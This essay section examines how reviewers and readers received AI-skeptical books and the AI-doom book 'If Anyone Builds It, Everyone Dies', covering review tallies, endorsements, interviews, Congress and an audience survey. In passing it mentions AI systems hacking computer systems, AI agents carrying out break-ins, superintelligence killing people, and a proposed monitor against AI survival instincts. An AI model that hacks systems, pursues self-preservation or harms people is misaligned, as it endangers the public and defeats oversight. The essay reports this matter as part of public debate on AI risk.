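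### Who reviewed the skeptics?

AI safety writers reviewed skeptical books too, but on blogs and forums. In *"The AI Con" Con*, Bentham's Bulldog complained that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology they discuss. That is a reasonable objection to their claims about what AI can do, but less so to their claims about employers. A reviewer of *More Everything Forever* on the futurist blog dw2 gave "three cheers" to Becker's account of Silicon Valley's moral certainty, but accused him of attacking strawmen instead of the real concerns about superintelligence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader published chapter-by-chapter notes on the same book and found it to be the "now familiar leftist critique" they had expected.

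*Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, includes the most thorough disclosure. The reviewer mentions being a longtime fan of Doctorow and having just finished a weeklong course with BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. The reviewer also says an AI model drafted the section rebutting Doctorow's claim that AI risk is invented.

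No newspaper or general magazine seems to have asked an AI safety writer to review a skeptical book, whereas The Atlantic and the Times Literary Supplement had the doom book reviewed by Becker and Marcus, both established critics of the industry. Two reviews are too few to show a bias. Becker and Marcus were already known to general readers, while many safety writers have their own newsletters and little need for an editor to publish them. *If Anyone Builds It* was also a bigger news event than *The AI Con*, so editors had more reason to look for a well-known opponent to review it. Even so, few readers of newspaper reviews learned what someone worried about superintelligence thinks of the skeptics, although subscribers to The Atlantic could read a skeptic's view of the doom argument.

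The table covers the reviews by participants that have a clear verdict. A dash means no known objection to a specific step.

| Reviewer | Book | Published in | Verdict | Stake | Step disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker | *If Anyone Builds It* | The Atlantic | Hostile | Wrote a book against Yudkowsky's ideas | — |
| Marcus | *If Anyone Builds It* | Times Literary Supplement | Mixed | Wrote his own book and favors other kinds of AI | That AI would try to kill everyone, and would win |
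| Collier | *If Anyone Builds It* | Asterisk | Hostile | Rationalist who worries about superintelligence | That people get only one attempt |
| MacAskill | *If Anyone Builds It* | Online | Hostile | Founder of effective altruism | The comparison with evolution, and the remedy |
| Hashim | *If Anyone Builds It* | Transformer | Mixed | Shares the authors' concern | — |
| Shlegeris | *If Anyone Builds It* | Effective Altruism Forum | Mixed | AI safety researcher | The remedy |
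| Alexander | *If Anyone Builds It* | Astral Codex Ten | Favorable | Co-wrote a competing forecast | — |
| Mowshowitz | *If Anyone Builds It* | His newsletter | Favorable | Writes regularly about AI risk | The remedy |
| Bentham's Bulldog | *The AI Con* | His newsletter | Hostile | Defends longtermism | That AI is mostly useless |
| dw2 | *More Everything Forever* | Blog | Mixed | Worries about superintelligence | That superintelligence is no concern |
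| Forum reviewer | *The Reverse Centaur's Guide* | Effective Altruism Forum | Mixed | Took a course in AI safety | That AI risk is invented |

### Reviews of both groups together

Stephen Marche's joint review of *If Anyone Builds It* and *The AI Con* in the New York Times also covered a third book, Richard Susskind's *How to Think About AI* (Simanaitis, 2025, *A.I. Primers*). Marche complained that the public sees AI as "either the gold rush or the apocalypse". He preferred Susskind's book and praised it for avoiding both fear-mongering and casual dismissal, but he thought its most perceptive point was that "we don't know much".

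Marche took a position between the two books, but it was much closer to *The AI Con* than to the doom book. He wrote that Bender and Hanna had "found a rich lode to mine" and agreed with them that AI in education lets students complete tasks without learning anything. He also described claims about superintelligence as perpetually "just around the corner", as a skeptic would.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the statement in Marche's review that the book fails to define its terms. He was right that the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. But he was somewhat unfair to Marche, who, in the passage Simanaitis quotes, attributes the complaint to critics of "A.I. doomerism" and applies it to that whole way of thinking.

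Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, groups doom and optimism together as two forms of the same hype in the Religion News Service essay, which combines *The AI Con* with Becker's review of the doom book. Bender and Hanna put it as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". Johnson's best example is a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon, evidently thinking it would help sell Alexa+, shows the assistant killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

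There is some history behind the idea. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and Sam Altman has said Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Warnings may well have drawn people into building the thing they warned about, but the warnings could still be true. Johnson also compares Yudkowsky to Jonah, whose prophecy of destruction only made people more devoted. In the biblical story, the people of Nineveh change their ways and the city survives, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares hope will happen with AI.

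Vox came closer to presenting a dispute over how to read the same evidence. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* compares the doom story with the view that AI is "normal technology", to which society can adapt as it did to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, now call their newsletter "normal technology". The article compares switching between the two stories to seeing the same drawing as a rabbit and then as a duck. If that comparison is right, "normal technology" is a worldview too, though Vox accuses only the doomers of selling one in its headline.

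Few reviews covered a skeptical book and a doom book together. Editors more often paired a book with one that didn't contradict it. Bishop reviewed *The AI Con* with *Empire of AI*, Michael Noetel reviewed *If Anyone Builds It* with *Empire of AI*, and James Gleick's *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* covered *The AI Con* with *The Line*, a book about whether AI could count as a person.

### A tally of the reviews

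The tally combines the trade reviews, the outside reviews of each group listed in the earlier tables, and the participants' reviews above. It counts Marche's verdicts on *The AI Con* and *If Anyone Builds It* separately. A review is favorable if the critic recommends the book or mostly praises it, hostile if the critic mostly rejects it, and mixed if substantial praise comes with a substantial objection. A review disputes a step if it challenges the proposed remedy or a particular claim or inference that the argument needs. Calling a book one-sided, badly written or vague doesn't count.

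Marcus's review is mixed. He calls the book "deeply flawed" and says it should be read "with an immense amount of salt", but he agrees with eight of its points and finds its case thoughtfully and entertainingly presented. He presents the book as an exaggerated warning. He also disputes a step in its argument, denying that a superintelligence would necessarily try to kill people or necessarily succeed.

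| Group | Kind of reviewer | Favorable | Mixed | Hostile | Dispute a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Trade | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| Skeptical | Outside critics | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 14 |
| Skeptical | Participants | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Skeptical | All | 19 | 4 | 1 | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Doom | Trade | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Doom | Outside critics | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 of 12 |
| Doom | Participants | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 of 8 |
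| Doom | All | 9 | 6 | 8 | 11 of 23 (48%) |

Reviewers most often presented the skeptical books as debunking and the doom book as a warning. Even excluding reviews by participants in the debate, the skeptical books were received better, with 19 of 21 reviews favorable, compared with 7 of 15 for the doom book. The participants' reviews are worth reading despite their stake in the debate, because 8 of 11 disputed a specific step in the book's argument, compared with 8 of 36 reviews by everyone else.

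The prediction in the doom book's title, that everyone will die, is an obvious claim for critics to challenge, and few critics checked the skeptics' claims about how AI works. The higher share of disputes over the doom book therefore doesn't mean its argument is worse.

The sample is small and hand-picked, and another reader might code several reviews differently. Collier's, for instance, could count as mixed, since she agrees that the danger is serious. Some verdicts rest on passages that other people chose to quote, so the count of disputed steps is a minimum. Favorable reviews of the skeptical books are easier to find because authors and publishers collect them, and attacks on *If Anyone Builds It* are easier to find because they were reported as news. Adding reviews from outside the tally could also change the shares. *The AI Con – A Critical Look At AI Hype*, on the legal technology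 site LLRX, argues that Bender and Hanna dislike how generative AI works so much that they won't admit it can produce good results. Reason's long rebuttal of the doom book disputes several steps.

The 24 reviews of skeptical books cover four titles, and half of the reviews are of *The AI Con*. All 23 reviews of doom books are of *If Anyone Builds It*, so the tally can't separate what critics think of the doom argument from what they think of Yudkowsky.

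## Who the readers were

No published survey seems to compare the readers of skeptical and doom books. The evidence is indirect, such as who recommended each book, which programs interviewed its authors, and what a few readers wrote afterward. It suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to people of very different politics, while most endorsements of *The AI Con* came from critics of the technology industry. Many of the people who wrote about reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already followed the subject. Far more is known about its audience than about any skeptical book's, because MIRI's staff publicizes each appearance.

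### Endorsements

The recommendations printed with a book show whom its publisher hopes to reach. For *If Anyone Builds It*, MIRI sought endorsements from well beyond AI research. The economist and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier praised the book. Several endorsers came from national security. Jack Shanahan is a retired three-star general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, Suzanne Spaulding was an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, and R.P. Eddy and Jon Wolfsthal worked at the National Security Council. Entertainers who endorsed the book included Stephen Fry, Mark Ruffalo and the musician Grimes.

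A general's approval helps reassure shoppers who see the title and may wonder whether the authors are cranks. The officials' approval also suits the book's purpose, since only governments could agree to the treaty it proposes.

These endorsements are weaker evidence of how persuasive the book is. MIRI staff said they had mostly picked people whose support would be useful, and had expected several of them, including Bernanke and Schneier, to disagree with the book. But a publisher prints only the favorable replies. Some people who received copies never answered, and a number of officials in Congress and the executive branch praised the book privately but wouldn't comment in public. Bernanke's endorsement came partly through a supporter who passed an advance copy to a family that knew him. Schneier had written in 2023 that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction, so his endorsement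 may mean only that he thought people should read the book.

*The AI Con* had different admirers. The New Zealand bookseller The Nile reproduces ten recommendations, including those of the musician Brian Eno, the economists Yanis Varoufakis and Ha-Joon Chang, the left-wing writer Grace Blakeley and the artist Karla Ortiz. Chang calls the book a "field manual" for people who want to fight for a more humane economy. The broadcaster Aleks Krotoski recommends it to "those who don't want to believe the hype", who are presumably skeptical already. Another endorser, Timnit Gebru, has written with Bender and founded the institute where Hanna works.

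None of the ten is a conservative politician, a military officer or an executive at an AI company. That fits a book about how employers use AI against workers, but a conservative browsing in a shop would conclude that the book is for someone else. Bodley Head publishes both this book and *If Anyone Builds It* in Britain, so the contrast probably reflects the authors' aims and contacts more than the publisher's habits.

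*If Anyone Builds It* gained more admirers after publication, and they were even more varied. MIRI (2025) posted that Whoopi Goldberg had recommended it on *The View*, a daytime talk show, and that the film director Kathryn Bigelow was reading it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump who agrees with Goldberg on very little else, called it "a must read for every person in this nation" on his program *War Room*.

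Goldberg recommended the book on national television in mid-October, after it had left the hardcover bestseller list, and the recommendation doesn't seem to have brought it back.

### Interviews and podcasts

Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to audiences that seldom overlap. MIRI lists CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, along with podcasts and online shows. These include Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, which has a largely liberal following; Hank Green, who makes popular science videos; Sam Harris, who discusses philosophy and politics; and *Breaking Points*, which pairs a host from the left with one from the right. The pattern continued in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) recommends Soares's long interviews with Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, and Americano, a podcast from the conservative Spectator. Soares also spoke at a CNBC meeting for chief executives.

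This variety was useful to MIRI, which told donors that people seem more receptive when they hear about the problem "through their own trusted channels". It also said the interviews had received millions of views, which is many times the number of copies the book has probably sold. But a view can last a few seconds, and one fan may account for several views.

Interviews can also replace a book, since someone who has listened to Soares for an hour knows the main argument and may see no reason to spend $30. An ordinary author would lose income this way, but it suited MIRI, which mainly wanted to spread the argument.

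The skeptics' best-documented interviews were with newspapers, public radio and specialist outlets. Bender and Hanna's podcast probably attracts mostly people who already suspect that AI is hype. But Bender's many foreign-language interviews may have reached more people in continental Europe than MIRI's did.

People rarely heard the skeptical and doom arguments in the same place. One exception was Zeteo, a subscription news site founded by the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan. In September 2026 it published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares 2026) and promised an opposing essay the next day by Paris Marx, the skeptical author of *Hyperscale*. The editor introduced them as two sides of a "contentious issue". Zeteo's subscribers could compare the arguments more easily than most people who bought either kind of book.

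### Reading groups and campuses

Some readers wanted to discuss the book with others. On publication day, Raemon announced a group on LessWrong in *Salt Lake City reading group for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The listing shows that people were organizing outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the movement is based, although anyone who saw it was already on Yudkowsky's old forum. The technical writer Tom Johnson's *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2026), written for his blog's AI book club, is better evidence of readers from outside the movement. Johnson found the book enjoyable and easy to read, but thought AI doom less visceral than nuclear war.

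The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, tried to get readers involved in AI safety after they finished the book. Its sign-up page, *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*, invites them to subscribe for news on the subject and points them to the center's own textbook.

Wolfsthal, who had endorsed the book, interviewed Soares at the Washington bookshop Politics and Prose in September 2025. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard, organized by the university's science division and library with the Harvard Book Store, and a clip from it spread widely on TikTok. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was due to debate the policy writer Dean Ball at Yale's Buckley Institute, but Ball's travel was delayed and Bourgon spoke without an opponent.

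The skeptics also had campus audiences, including the one at Bender's talk at the Stevens Institute of Technology. Narayanan and Kapoor hoped that teachers would assign *AI Snake Oil*, though that doesn't show how many did. Students who are assigned a book are less likely than other readers to be reading it because they agree with it.

### Congress

The best-known reader of *If Anyone Builds It* in American politics is Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. In January 2026 he held up a copy at a hearing, recommended it, and said the title alone made the point. The next month he announced that he was pushing legislation to control AI, and MIRI noted that the announcement cited the book.

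Sherman was worried about AI long before the book came out, but it gave him something to hold up and a title people would remember. His office published his June 2026 speech to UCLA graduates in *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). He quoted his speech to the class of 2005, which predicted that engineers were "roughly three decades away" from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. He called AI's threat to human existence his highest concern about the technology "both then and now".

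He doesn't follow its argument closely, either. He told the graduates that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a self-aware AI to find humanity "annoying and threatening". They do think an AI might see people as a threat, since people could build a rival to it. But they mainly expect it to kill people out of indifference, and their case doesn't require it to be self-aware.

Sherman also proposes a different remedy from the book's. His bill would fund research on what he calls "the small box on top of the big box", a monitor that would stop an AI from developing ambition or a survival instinct. He thinks a pause in AI research is unlikely, whereas the book's authors want governments to stop it. He also suggests that the 1970 nuclear nonproliferation treaty might serve as a model, which is closer to their plan.

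Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers in briefing Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. At the end of April 2026 he hosted an online forum on AI's threat to human existence and called for countries to cooperate as they had on nuclear weapons. The briefing may have influenced him, but senators who ask for a briefing are usually already interested in the subject.

MIRI reported in late 2025 that members of Congress had said the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking". It didn't name them or describe what had changed, and it was asking donors for $6 million at the time. The claim is still plausible, given the officials who had praised the book privately. MIRI itself cautioned that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence or to know how much of it would lead to action. At his forum four months later, Sanders said there had been "no serious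 discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, so any influence the book had on senators hadn't yet changed the debate there.

MIRI also spoke to legislators directly. Bourgon testified about superintelligence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, and its staff regularly met policymakers in Washington. A member of Congress who took the danger more seriously after a meeting and a free copy of the book might not know which had persuaded them.

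Legislators may have paid attention to the skeptics too. A skeptical book is most likely to be useful in narrower disputes, such as whether a county should buy software to score defendants, and a citation in a policy paper on bail attracts less attention than a congressman holding up a book with "Everyone Dies" on the cover.

### What readers wrote

People who publish long reviews of a book are unusual readers, but some explain what they believed beforehand. One LessWrong user wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* after seeing forum members wonder how outsiders were responding. The reviewer wasn't a rationalist and hadn't thought much about AI risk, but knew LessWrong slightly, followed Scott Alexander's blog, and had picked up the book because of Alexander's review. People with no connection to the rationalist movement were probably less likely to post on LessWrong.

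*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* is by someone who had already read several popular introductions to the subject. Yudkowsky's own case was scattered across well over a million words of blog posts, and this reader wanted a single clear statement of it. The book mostly provided one, which is valuable but doesn't mean it changed the reader's mind. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is by another reader who had looked forward to the book but was disappointed.

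The clearest report of a changed mind is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, by a blogger who posts as cipher. In an earlier post, written after reading 49 of the book's 233 pages, cipher had criticized its arguments as simplistic. In the second post, cipher promises to explain how Yudkowsky and Soares "changed my mind", but stands by the earlier criticism. Among other new objections, cipher criticizes a story in which an OpenAI model hacks a computer system, because people had prompted the model to do so. A Forbes columnist, whom MIRI quoted on Bluesky, also finished the book "far more concerned" than before.

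Williams, who reviewed the book in November 2026, had spent the year reading both positive and negative accounts of AI, which is probably uncommon. Aaron Hughey, who praised *The AI Con*, and the forum reader who took notes on *More Everything Forever* both seem to have kept the opinions they started with.

Average ratings are weak evidence of whether a book changed its readers' minds. Soon after publication, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that *If Anyone Builds It* had 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, where people tend to give lower ratings. People who find the title ridiculous seldom buy the book, and some of the high ratings may come from readers who already believed its argument.

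### Testing whether people changed their minds

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Soares's Harvard talk, although it concerns listeners, not readers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions at the start and end of the evening. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after surveys of 89 of them.

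The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing a range, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. About four in five were at least moderately familiar with the argument. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and thirteen were retired.

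The table shows how the answers changed. It omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

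The newcomers' estimates most likely moved more because the argument was new to them, while the others had heard it and made up their minds. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference wasn't due to the newcomers having more room to move. If the same is true of the book, its launch campaign was least likely to reach the most persuadable readers, since MIRI had aimed much of it at people who knew the argument well. The result for experts comes from only two people, so it doesn't mean much.

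The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer raised it. But the survey had no comparison group. Some people may have given higher answers out of politeness after an hour with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the rise looks larger than it was. Nobody asked the audience again a month later. Soares also helped write up the results of his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

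After hearing the book's coauthor, the typical listener thought disaster was more likely than not, but not close to certain. Even taken at face value, these answers fall short of the book's conclusion.

Scott Alexander used a better design years earlier, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He assigned people essays about AI risk by the last digit of their birth dates, and gave one group an unrelated essay on the idea that people live in a computer simulation. Birth dates have nothing to do with opinions about AI, so any later difference between that group and the others should come from the essays. Alexander also removed the authors' names so that readers would judge the content.

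Someone could test the books in the same way by giving people *If Anyone Builds It*, *AI Snake Oil* or an unrelated book and questioning them months later. The skeptical books would need different questions, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want readers to distrust particular products. A reader could finish *AI Snake Oil* as afraid of superintelligence as before but refuse to let a program screen job applicants, which its authors would count as a success.

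### Public opinion

Polls can't supply the missing information about readers, even if they show public concern about AI rising after September 2025, because the books sold too few copies for their readers to show up in an ordinary poll. If each of 100,000 copies, the top of the favored forecast for *If Anyone Builds It*, had gone to a different American adult, about one adult in 2,700 would have one. A poll of 1,000 people would usually include none of them.

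The book could still have influenced opinion through interviews and news coverage, but much of the public was already concerned. Kestin and Soares cite a poll from July 2023, more than two years before the book came out, in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed when asked the same question in 2024. Because the two groups differed so much, comparing polls of different populations could easily suggest a trend that isn't there.

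The book's influence on public opinion is hard to isolate because many other things happened in the year after publication. *The AI Doc*, the documentary MIRI promoted, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, so it may have reached as many people in that time as the book did in a year. AI agents then carried out break-ins, which Yudkowsky and Soares described in their anniversary post alongside Anthropic's discovery that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. The skeptical books' influence is also hard to isolate, because GPT-5's disappointing release in August 2025 gave people a reason to doubt the industry's promises whether or not they had heard of Bender and Hanna.

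Legislators were alarmed by September 2026, but *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) linked their alarm to warnings that week from people inside Anthropic. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Max Tegmark also said that concern was finally breaking through in Washington. The occasion was a bipartisan Senate briefing and a conference that featured Sanders and Bannon. Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Sanders and appeared on Bannon's show, so they may deserve some credit. But Tegmark was asking for an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves medicines, which is a much milder remedy than a worldwide halt.

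News about AI also created an audience for the book's author. A year after the book came out, Zeteo's editor said the site was publishing Soares and Marx because several AI researchers and executives had just warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade.
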